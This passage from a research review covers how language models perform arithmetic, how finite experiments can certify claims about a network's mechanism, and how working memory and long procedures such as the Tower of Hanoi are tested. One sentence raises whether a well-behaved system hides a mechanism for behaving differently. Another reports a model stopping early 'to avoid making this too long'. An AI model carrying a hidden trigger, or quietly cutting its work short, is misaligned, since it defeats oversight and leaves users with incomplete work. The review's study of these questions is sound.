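One weakness of the account is that Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories by looking at activation patterns, and counted a neuron as belonging to a category if the overlap was at least 60 percent. Another, which they noted, is that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently.

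In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) extended the analysis to word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. They concluded that such failures come from how the shared neurons are activated, not from separate circuits. However, the copied activations probably already contain the answer, so the repair is better evidence that the formats share a final route to the answer than of where the failed run went wrong.

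Earlier research found that language models store numbers partly as angles, as Nanda and colleagues' network does. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, which writes its answers one digit at a time. The paper identified 22 directions in the model's internal vectors. Swapping the values along these directions between two problems usually swapped the answers. Swapping only the 11 most angle-like directions produced 23 percent of the full effect in Gemma, compared with 84 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. A procedure found in one language model may therefore explain little of how another works.

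They also compared sums written as text with sums shown as images. Applying the directions found for text to images, and vice versa, recovered 53 percent of the effect on average. After a rotation and a change of scale, it recovered 91 percent. Standard similarity measures could not have revealed the difference, because they give identical and rotated representations the same score.

In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues found a procedure that is close to the correct one but imprecise. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, and rounding down gives the carry, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this running value with some noise and then rounds it. A value of 0.98 could then easily produce a carry of 1 instead of 0. This would explain why the model's errors are usually off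 by one and cluster where the value is close to a whole number. The model can therefore get most random sums right without carrying digit by digit, the method taught in school.

### Comparing attention with what the task requires

Most of these studies start with a trained model and look for its procedure, but *Attend or Perish* (2025) starts with the correct solution. For each of six tasks, a program writes out that solution and records which earlier tokens are necessary for each new one. The tasks, which all have unlimited possible inputs, are reversing a string, long addition, long multiplication, translating symbols with a given table, counting upward from a number, and a version of the flip-flop task with several one-bit memories.

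The study fine-tuned the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 on each task and combined the attention maps of all its layers into one estimate of how much each token influenced each output. It then calculated the share of attention that fell on the necessary tokens.

| Task | Accuracy, training range | Attention on necessary tokens | Accuracy, outside it | Attention on necessary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
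| Reversing | 95.8% | 8.4% | 53.8% | 4.5% |
| Long addition | 96.9% | 13.8% | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| Long multiplication | 86.0% | 4.3% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Flip-flop | 100% | 18.5% | 99.2% | 14.6% |
| Symbol translation | 100% | 16.7% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Counting upward | 100% | 44.3% | 65.7% | 37.7% |

These average shares show that a model can be perfect in the training range while most of its measured attention goes to tokens it does not need. Because they are averages, we cannot tell from them how many of the right answers came with the right attention pattern. Outside the training range, the share of attention on needed tokens fell on all six tasks, most sharply on symbol translation, where accuracy went from 100 percent to zero.

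A low share of attention on the necessary tokens is weak evidence that a model isn't following a correct procedure, because attention to irrelevant tokens does no harm if those tokens add little to the result. The study acknowledges this, but argues that a model that completely ignores the necessary tokens cannot be following a correct procedure. The attention maps are therefore more useful for ruling out procedures than for confirming them.

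Outside the training range, wrong answers came with less attention on the necessary tokens than right answers did in reversing (2.4 against 4.6 percent) and counting (36.9 against 41.4 percent). In the flip-flop task, wrong answers came with about twice as much attention on these tokens as right ones (38.3 against 19.5 percent), so the model was evidently attending to the right tokens and still failing. Both flip-flop figures are higher than the 14.6 percent reported for all cases together, so they cannot come from the same calculation, and the size of the difference between right and wrong answers is uncertain.

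### What finite experiments can certify

Interventions are more informative than maps, but each one tests a single input, and no experiment includes every input. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked which claims about a network's internal mechanism a finite number of experiments can establish.

They consider claims that some number calculated from the mechanism exceeds a threshold. A certificate is a rule that decides when to stop experimenting and accept the claim, and accepts a false claim with probability at most α. Their result depends on a quantity they call the information distance:

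$$D^*=\max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_{\theta}\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

Here θ is the actual mechanism and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, including those on the boundary. Each $a$ is a type of experiment, $w_a$ is the share of trials of that type, and KL is the average evidence that one such trial gives for θ over θ′. $D^*$ is the average evidence per trial against the θ′ that is hardest to rule out, under the best plan of experiments.

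If $D^*$ is zero, a certificate accepts the claim with probability at most α, however many trials it uses, so the experiments cannot establish the claim. If $D^*$ is positive, any certificate that is sure to accept the claim needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average, which is about 300 when α is 5 percent and $D^*$ is 0.01. He and colleagues also proved that a method with no advance knowledge of the mechanism reaches this minimum as α approaches zero.

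Behavioral tests alone sometimes cannot separate two different mechanisms. For example, He and colleagues constructed a recurrent network and a chain without feedback that respond to every input with the same probabilities, so no number of tests that set the input and read the output at the response time can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

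They then examined 30 recurrent networks trained on running parity, all with 100 percent accuracy. For each one they looked for the smallest set of hidden units that tracks the parity. To test a set, they replaced its activations with those from another string and checked whether the output changed to match the other string's parity. When this had to succeed more than 90 percent of the time, the smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

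Language models vary in the same way. Ten copies of the small model Pythia-160m, trained identically except for their random starting points, were all 91 to 99 percent accurate at working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The answer depended on a single attention head in two of the copies, two heads in four, and three or more in the other four.

A certificate requires many more trials when the success rate is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 90 percent, certifying a best set of heads that succeeds 91 percent of the time takes about four times as many trials as certifying one that succeeds 92 percent of the time. In seven larger language models, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Estimating success from 100 prompts, as is usual, would have led to accepting 38 percent of the false claims that were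 close to the threshold.

The certified claims are about where a network holds an answer, such as "at most three heads are enough". To certify instead that a network uses the Clock procedure, someone would first have to express that claim as a measurable quantity with a threshold, and the dispute over modular addition suggests that researchers would not agree on which quantity to use.

### When the internal route does not matter

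For many purposes, there is no need to look inside the network. Someone who needs correct sums modulo 59 can test all 3,481 pairs and ignore whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Under the definition used here, a network has also learned an algorithm if it uses any procedure that works on every valid input, so which procedure it uses matters only as evidence about untested inputs.

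This reply is sound when complete testing is possible. When it isn't, researchers can sometimes predict failures that the test score doesn't show by inspecting the network, as happened when Gatmiry and colleagues removed a layer from their sorting networks.

He and colleagues give two examples of questions about the mechanism itself. One is whether a well-behaved system contains a hidden mechanism for behaving differently, and the other is whether a machine has the internal organization that some theories associate with consciousness. Correct behavior on every input would settle the first question for practical purposes, since a mechanism that no input can trigger does no harm, but it would leave the second open.

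## Measuring how much a transformer can hold and retrieve

Researchers also use synthetic tasks to measure a network's working memory, which here means the information from earlier input that it can hold or retrieve and use correctly. They make the task larger until the network fails and treat the last size it handled as its working memory capacity.

Lu and colleagues reported scores for their frozen GPT-2, which they called a frozen pretrained transformer (FPT), on elementwise XOR of five-bit strings. They added that the model still solved the task on strings of more than 256 bits, "hinting that FPT has a fairly large working memory". Two years later, Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, estimated the working memory of a much more capable model at around three letters.

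### Elementwise XOR at 256 bits

Lu and colleagues report the 256-bit result in one sentence, with no table or training details. The network was still perfect at that length after training, probably on strings of the same length, so the result is not evidence of length generalization.

The test also could not measure capacity beyond n = 512, because two strings of n bits take up 2n tokens and GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024.

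Each answer depends on only two bits of the input, the current token of the second string and the token exactly n places before it. The first string contains 256 bits of information, about as much as 54 random letters. GPT-2 doesn't have to compress it, because it keeps a separate vector for every bit. The perfect score shows that a trained GPT-2 can find one token among several hundred by its position.

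### Storage and access

A recurrent network has a harder job, because its state has a fixed size. Suppose the state has b bits and the task is to copy a random string of L bits. Once the string has ended, whatever the network writes depends only on its state. The state has at most 2^b possible values, so the network can write at most 2^b different copies, but there are 2^L possible strings. The chance that it copies a random string correctly is therefore at most

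$$2^{\,b-L}$$

A state that is one bit too small to hold the string fails at least half the time, and one that is ten bits too small succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. More training or more weights cannot help, because the weights are the same for every string. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved this bound in *Repeat After Me* for every model with a fixed-size state, including the LSTM and newer state-space models such as Mamba.

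The same argument applies to elementwise XOR, because the network must carry all n bits of the first string to the second. A recurrent network that solved the task at n = 256 would need at least 256 bits of state. Lu and colleagues' LSTM easily had that much, but it scored at chance even on five-bit strings.

A transformer keeps every token, so its limit is in finding the right one. Jelassi and colleagues built a two-layer transformer that copies a string. To choose the next token, it takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same run in the input, and writes the token that came after it. This goes wrong only if some run occurs twice. For random strings of L letters from an alphabet of D, and runs of length r, the probability of a repeat is below L²/D^r. With 1,000 letters from an alphabet of 26, this bound is 8.4 percent for runs of five and less than one in 200,000 for runs of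 eight. Slightly longer runs therefore allow much longer strings, and the network's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights each, and an LSTM with about 40 million. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The researchers also trained all the networks on strings of up to 50 letters until they copied them perfectly, then measured exact-match accuracy on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than 50 letters, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. One transformer was nearly perfect at 1,000 letters. Some of its attention heads could attend only to the last few tokens, and others could attend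 to all previous tokens but had no information about position.

Mamba and the LSTM failed far below the memory bound, so they had probably not learned to use the storage they had. A state of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers, for example, has room for about 6,800 random letters.

The transformer that copied 1,000 letters had not learned to copy every string either. When Jelassi and colleagues planted the same run of letters at two places in a string, accuracy dropped if the run was five letters or longer, but not if it was shorter. The network was apparently searching for runs of about five letters, as in the construction. It can copy long random strings because they rarely contain repeats of that length. By this report's definition the procedure is a shortcut, even though it passed a test at 20 times the training length.

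Another of their experiments kept the lookup the same and changed only how much a network had to store. The network had to find a given run of letters in a string and write what followed it. When the run came after the string, the network had to store the whole string, and models with a fixed-size state did poorly on strings longer than the 30 tokens they had trained on. When the run came first, these models could store just the run and ignore everything that didn't match, and they generalized perfectly and outperformed some of the transformers.

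Pretrained language models show a similar difference. Jelassi and colleagues gave models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer they tested (410 million weights) outperformed the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion).

A transformer keeps every token in its context, but it has to learn to retrieve them. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, gave models a short story in which a character reads two lists of nouns. They measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. When the second list repeated ten unrelated nouns in the same order, GPT-2's surprisal was 2 percent of its value on the first list. It was 58 percent when the nouns came back in a different order and 96 percent when they were new, so GPT-2 had retrieved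 both the words and their order. A transformer with random weights and the same tokens available showed no retrieval. An LSTM trained on text retrieved mainly the first few words, only across short gaps, and without their order.

### Letters that came n places ago

Most attempts to measure the working memory of large language models use the n-back task, which psychologists have given to people since the 1950s. Letters appear one at a time, and for each one the participant reports whether it matches the letter n places earlier. For the letters K T K R, the 2-back answer is yes at the second K and no at the R.

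Gong and colleagues gave ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 version, 50 sequences of 24 letters for each n from 1 to 3. Eight letters in each sequence were matches. They scored the answers with a measure called d′:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model reports, the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it wrongly reports as matches, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. d′ corrects for a bias toward one answer. A model that always answered "no match" would be right on 16 of the 24 letters, or 67 percent, but its d′ would be 0. Gong and colleagues defined capacity as the n at which d′ falls to around 1. A model equally good at matches and non-matches has a d′ of 1 when it gets 69 percent right.

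By this standard ChatGPT's capacity was around 3 in three of the four letter versions of the task, and lower when each letter came with random symbols. Human performance also typically drops sharply at n = 3. Gong and colleagues suggested that the limit might come from the model's architecture. GPT-4 did far better, but they did not test it beyond n = 3 because of the cost, so they could not determine its limit.

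Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, objected that a model might fail because it has misunderstood the task. They used the same letter sequences, gave each model a solved example, and had it name the letter it was comparing with the current one. This shows which letter the model retrieved, whereas a yes-or-no answer is often right by luck. The table gives the share of letters retrieved correctly.

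| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 14 billion weights | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Given 2-back or 3-back instructions, Qwen almost always named the previous letter, which is the right answer to the 1-back task. A person who did this would seem to have misunderstood the instructions. Gemma began the 2-back sequences doing the right task but drifted toward 1-back about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with 1-back responses, it became more likely to continue that way, so part of its decline came from copying its own mistakes.

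These data alone can't easily separate misunderstanding from a memory limit, because a model that cannot look two places back might do the easier task instead. But Hu and Lewis also gave Qwen practice sequences of only four letters, with a correction after every answer, and in ten attempts it never got two answers in a row right. Such short sequences put almost no load on memory, which suggests that Qwen misunderstood the task.

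The results for Llama, the strongest model in the table, depended heavily on how the task was presented. Its retrieval accuracy fell to 57 percent at 10-back, but reached 72 percent when the prompt first showed solved examples of every easier version. On 3-back, replacing the long example with short interactive practice reduced retrieval accuracy from 93 to 62 percent. The yes-or-no score at 10-back was 72 percent without the easier examples, little better than the 67 percent for always answering "different".

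### Why language models fail at n-back

If the letters stay in the input, something must go wrong when the model looks them up. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed that attention spreads over too many letters. For each n from 1 to 6, they trained 50 transformers on the task, using 800 sequences. Each network had one layer, one attention head and no feedforward network. During training, attention gathered on the letter n places back, and the networks answered more accurately at positions where that letter received more weight.

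Gong and Zhang measured the spread as the entropy of the attention weights, which is 0 when all the weight is on one token and largest when every token has an equal share. As n rose, entropy rose and accuracy fell, but this correlation does not prove that one caused the other. Most of the networks with more layers or heads scored above 95 percent for every n they tried, with slight declines, so the one-layer result may not apply to language models, which have dozens of layers.

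Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested the explanation on 15 pretrained models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. Each sequence contained four lures, which are letters that match an earlier letter at a nearby but wrong distance. In the sequence K T R K, the second K is a lure on the 2-back task because the matching K is three places back. The prompt showed three solved sequences and the correct answers to earlier letters, so models could not copy their own errors. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at n = 1 to 0.91 at n = 4 and 0.52 at n = 6. At n = 2, models reported a match on 79 percent of lures whose matching letter was one place away from the target position, but on only 4 percent of other non-matches.

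Gong used patching to find the heads that perform the task, then examined the true matches that the models missed. If spreading attention were the cause, these heads should have attended to the wrong place when the model erred. They did so in only 16 percent of the misses at n = 2, 7 percent at n = 3 and 8 percent at n = 4. In the rest, the heads attended to the right letter and the error arose later.

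Gong then compared two interventions across 43 combinations of model and n. Sharpening the heads' attention raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about each item's letter, except the target's, raised d′ in 42 of the 43 cases, by a median of 0.60. In the largest model, it raised d′ on the 3-back task from 1.60 to 3.38. Removing an equally large random part of the vectors made no difference. Removing the letter information requires knowing the target in advance, so it tests the cause but is not a practical remedy.

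Gong concluded that language models find the right item but misread it because the content of other items interferes. The evidence is strong for missed matches but weaker for lures. In more than 90 percent of the lure errors, a neighboring item, usually the lure, received more attention than the target. Gong responds that the heads attend to the current letter wherever it occurs, and that the model encodes how far back it was. A probe of the model's internal vectors could almost always tell lures from matches, though the model may not be able to use that information. The intervention acts at every layer, so it also makes a lure harder for a head to match with the current letter, and some of the gain may come from better searching. The finding that other items interfere holds either way, but the location of the bottleneck depends on whether the model fails at finding the item or at reading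 it.

Small trained transformers with two layers and learned position codes had a d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every n from 1 to 6. At that d′, a network without response bias makes fewer than one error in a thousand trials. The first layer can copy the letter from n places back to the current position, and the second can compare the two letters. The decline that Gong and Zhang found is therefore a property of one-layer networks, and pretrained models with 6 to 48 layers must fail for some other reason.

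More recent models do well on the easy versions of these tests. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were close to perfect on 1-back to 3-back. All nine also repeated lists of up to 20 digits without error, while the people managed 6.88 digits on average. One of the nine was a Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. In Hu and Lewis's study, a Llama 3.1 of the same size retrieved only 14 percent of the letters on 2-back, so the way a study presents the task probably matters as much as the size of the model.

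### Values that keep changing

In an n-back test with 24 letters, only a few earlier letters compete with the right one. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) makes the competition much stronger. Its test text repeatedly gives new words to 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "tools", in random order, and the model must then report the last word given for each category. The earlier words for the same category interfere with the last one, which psychologists call proactive interference.

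Wang and Sun varied the number of words per category from 3 to 400. Each doubling lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. The largest models still did fairly well at 400, while nearly all the medium-sized ones had dropped to zero accuracy. When each category had few words, the errors were mostly words given shortly before the last one. When each had many, models also reported words that had never appeared in the text. Instructions to forget or ignore the earlier words helped only slightly.

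More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a control with 46 categories and a fixed number of updates, changing only how many categories the model had to report. With text of the same length, Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when asked for two categories and less than 5 percent of the time when asked for all 46. Across 30 open models, a model's size predicted its resistance to interference, but its maximum context length did not.

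The control rules out input length as the main cause. It does not isolate interference from earlier values as cleanly as Wang and Sun suggest, because accuracy collapsed while the number of overwritten words stayed the same and the number of categories the model had to track and report together grew. The prompt names those categories before the list begins, so a model asked about two of them can also process the list differently.

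The order of the updates also mattered. When Wang and Sun gave all the updates in sequence instead of mixing the categories, accuracy stayed near perfect until the number of updates reached a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to near zero. If each model had one fixed capacity for updates, their order should not change the shape of the accuracy curve this much.

### Counting pairs and rules

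A simpler test gives each name one value that never changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, listed K names, each paired with a one-word task, and asked for the task of one person. They defined a model's capacity as the K at which its recall has fallen halfway from its score with a single pair to chance, which was 4 percent. For 11 pretrained models with up to 3 billion weights, the halfway load followed

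$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82}$$

where N is the number of weights and c is a constant. Doubling the size of a model multiplied its capacity by about 1.8, and a model ten times as large could hold 6.6 times as many pairs.

The exponent is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.67 to 1.25, and the 11 models come from four families. In a coarser test of larger models, however, capacity barely increased with size. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, had capacities of 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 pairs across a 29-fold increase in size. Models trained with more recent methods had a median capacity of 16 pairs, compared with 3 for older models, though the two groups overlapped.

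The halfway point says little about how many pairs a model can recall reliably. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted a curve in which the load K_q, at which a model keeps a share q of its single-pair performance, is

$$K_q = K_{50}\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The slope β describes how steeply recall falls as the load increases, and it lay between 0.5 and 1.8 for the models tested. A model with a halfway load of 40 pairs and a slope of 1 keeps 95 percent of its performance only up to a load of 40/19, or about two pairs. Its capacity could therefore be 40 or 2, depending on which threshold defines it. The models with the highest halfway loads also tended to have the gentlest slopes, which makes the gap between the two figures larger for them.

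Recall scores cannot show whether a model has lost a pair or merely failed to find it. Suppose a model retains the queried pair with probability s, gets at it with probability a, and otherwise guesses. If chance is g, its recall is

$$g + (1-g)\,s\,a$$

The score depends only on the product of s, the fraction of items the model retains, and a, the fraction of those it finds. A model that retains everything and finds half of it scores the same as one that retains half and finds all of that. Ravulapalli and Chadha argue that telling the two apart therefore requires interventions inside the network, which Gong attempted with n-back.

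Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, set a stricter threshold of 95 percent correct. The prompt lists rules, each for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program checks every replacement. Kutomanov estimated from 642,430 replacements by GPT-4o mini that the model can follow about 37 or 38 rules at this threshold. When every word in the text needed replacing, the estimate fell to 18 or 19.

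### How the same comparison gives 256 and 3

The results so far use different tasks, loads and thresholds.

| Test | Trained on the task? | What the model must find | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, frozen GPT-2 | yes | the bit n places back | perfect score | n above 256 |
| n-back, ChatGPT in 2023 | no | the letter n places back | d′ of about 1 | n around 3 |
| Pairs, OPT with 1.3 billion weights | no | the task paired with a name | halfway to chance | 38 pairs |
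| Rules, GPT-4o mini | no | the rule for the current word | 95% right | 37–38 rules |

The first two rows describe nearly the same task, because the XOR of two n-bit strings is the second half of an n-back test on bits. For example, 01101 followed by 11001 makes 0110111001. A 5-back test compares each of the last five bits with the bit five places earlier, and whether they match is no, yes, no, yes, yes. Writing 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes" gives 10100, the elementwise XOR of the two strings. Lu and colleagues' result therefore means that a partly trained GPT-2 passed a 256-back test.

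Training explains most of the difference. Lu and colleagues' network probably saw a single value of n throughout training and could build the distance into its position vectors, while ChatGPT had to work out the distance from a sentence of instructions. GPT-2 itself allows a direct comparison, because it was one of the 15 pretrained models in Gong's study. Prompted with instructions and three examples, it got worse as n rose from 1 to 6, as did the other 14. Gong's two-layer transformers, which were trained on the task, did not show this decline.

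Training also changes how the network searches. In a string of random bits, about half the earlier tokens match the current one, so searching by content is useless. The frozen GPT-2 looked up bits by position instead. The pretrained models in Gong's study looked for earlier copies of the current letter, which led them to the lures. Interference is therefore a much greater problem for a prompted model, even though strings of bits contain far more potential lures than Gong's sequences did.

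The choice of threshold alone can change the measured capacity by a factor of three. In Hu and Lewis's results, GPT-3.5 retrieved every letter correctly only at n = 1, so its capacity is 1 if retrieval must be perfect. If half the letters are enough, its capacity is 2, since it retrieved 51 percent at 2-back and 43 percent at 3-back. Gong and colleagues used a d′ of about 1 as the threshold and got a capacity of 3. The studies used slightly different prompts, but the three numbers can be explained without any change in the model. Nobody has reported how the frozen GPT-2's accuracy on XOR falls beyond the lengths it solved perfectly, so its capacity at the looser thresholds is unknown.

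### Whether the human term fits

Psychologists usually define working memory as the ability to store information briefly and manipulate it. XOR on two long strings requires little manipulation, since the network compares one pair of bits at a time and never has to replace stored information. Lu and colleagues' result therefore concerns only part of working memory in this sense. N-back and the overwritten categories come closer to the full definition because the relevant item keeps changing.

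The best argument for applying the term "working memory" to transformers is that some theories attribute the human limit to managing information rather than storing it. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, using transformers because they have no storage limit in such short tasks. Each symbol given to their small two-layer networks came with a label for one of two registers and an instruction to store or ignore it. For every symbol, the network had to report whether it matched the one last stored in that register. Trained networks learned to mark each symbol as stored or ignored, and to look up the right register when answering. They did so only if any symbol could appear in either register, because otherwise easier strategies worked. With more items to track, the networks showed limits resembling those of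 a small memory, and earlier training on a similar task reduced these limits.

Language models also resemble people in making more false alarms on lures than on other letters. But similar errors can have different causes, and the models' limits vary widely with training, prompt wording and input order. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore treat working memory as a family of tasks with no single capacity behind them. This fits the evidence better than saying that a transformer has a working memory of a certain size.

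Wang and colleagues wanted models that forget as people do, for example to simulate students reading a lesson. Telling a model to imitate a person with a limited memory had little effect on most tasks. On the digit, n-back and word recognition tasks, scores moved closer to human scores when the model had to read the material once, write at most four short notes, and answer from the notes alone.

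## Testing large language models and whether scores carry over

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2's adjustable parts on XOR before they tested it. Researchers who test a large language model usually skip this training and describe the task in a prompt. A low score may mean only that the model misread the instructions, as Qwen probably did on the n-back task. A high score is also hard to interpret, because outsiders don't know which input lengths the training data covered.

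### Tokens, scratchpads and code

In the XOR experiment each bit was one token. A large language model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may cut 01101011 into 011, 010 and 11. The network receives one number for each token and must have learned which bits that token stands for. To compute parity, the network must then know how many 1s each token contains, and to compute elementwise XOR it may have to compare bits at different positions within their tokens. Two models could follow the same procedure and still score differently because their tokenizers split the string differently.

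Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing their symbols carefully. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the letters a and b for some strings, because every tokenizer in the study kept them as separate tokens. For models whose tokenizers merge digits, they wrote each 0 as 000 and each 1 as 111.

Written intermediate steps make a much larger difference. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned each word a number from −99 to 99, then asked them to add up the values of the words on a list. They measured the longest list that each model summed correctly at least 80 percent of the time. When models had to answer immediately, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion weights, managed no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a version of that model trained to write a long scratchpad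 before answering (a "reasoning model"), managed more than 100. With a scratchpad, the test measures how well a model works from its own notes rather than what a fixed number of layers can compute.

A model that can run code may get a perfect score without doing the task itself. To find the XOR of two 1,000-bit strings, it can write one line of Python and report the output. The score then shows that the model can choose and write a suitable algorithm, but Python executes it. The model might fail on the same strings if it had to produce each bit itself. Even with code, it has to copy both strings into the program without a mistake, unless the program can read them from a file.

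Other tools similarly do part of the work for a model. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models to use an external memory, and its recurrent networks then solved logic problems on graphs of 1,000 nodes. The memory gave these networks storage beyond their fixed-size state.

### ListOps inside a story

Pan and Williams (2025), in *Context Is Not Comprehension*, gave ten language models 1,000 ListOps problems, each both as a bare expression and as a story of about 10,000 tokens that described the same calculation without stating any intermediate result. In their example, one crate of cryo-cells arrives at a spaceport, then two more, and the total is named the "Daily Cell Intake" without the number 3 being mentioned. A later passage compares the Daily Cell Intake with 4. The table shows exact-match accuracy for seven of the models, all from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

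| Model | Bare ListOps | Same problems in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 55.3% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.7% | 25.1% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 81.7% | 47.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 32.2% |

The perfect scores cover only expressions with at most eight operations, each with four to eight arguments, whereas Ito and colleagues tested their network on expressions with tens of thousands of tokens. The comparison between models is also uneven. Pan and Williams did not allow written steps, but the reasoning models they tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, write a scratchpad before the visible answer.

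Errors in the stories may explain part of the drop. Language models wrote the stories, and another language model compared each one with the original expression and discarded those with errors. If a faulty story got through, its official answer would be wrong, which would lower every model's score. But scores of 25 to 55 percent are probably too low for faulty stories to be the main cause. Success on bare ListOps did not guarantee that a model could do the same calculation when it first had to find the numbers in a story.

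### Puzzles with hundreds of moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) became the best-known test of whether a model can carry out a long procedure exactly. It used four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 and ten take 1,023.

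Shojaee and colleagues ran reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 25 samples for each puzzle size. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time, but accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and reached zero soon after. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help, although the models then only had to carry it out. The researchers concluded that these models fail to develop general problem-solving ability and have trouble with exact computation.

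Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that flaws in the test had caused much of the collapse. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original study scored the models as failing in these cases.

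Lawsen's other objection was about the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the solution with 12 disks but not 13. The models failed well before that, which Lawsen attributed to their cutting long answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves 15 disks, accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, compared with about 330,000 for writing out the moves. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate, and programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web. The result is good evidence that the models could write the algorithm, but it doesn't show that they could execute it.

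Shojaee and colleagues answered these objections in a revised version of their paper. They removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. In the remaining River Crossing puzzles, models still failed with as few as three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A limit on output length does not explain an error that early.

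Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without getting closer to the solution. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, the model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because few sequences of crossings are valid in those puzzles.

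The critics were right about the unsolvable puzzles, and the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles. But the early wrong moves in the Tower of Hanoi are still evidence that these models executed a known procedure unreliably. The models in this dispute all date from 2025, so the results do not describe current models.

### How small errors add up

Independent errors add up over the steps of a procedure, as they do over the bits of an output, unless the model corrects them. A model with 99.9 percent accuracy per step completes a 1,000-step procedure correctly with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent.

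| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Each row shifts the same curve to procedures ten times as long. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make a model useful on much longer procedures, even if it hardly changes scores on short problems. The curve can also make performance appear to collapse as problems get longer. At 99.5 percent accuracy per move, the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi is 86 percent with five disks, 28 percent with eight and 0.6 percent with ten, although the model is the same at every size.

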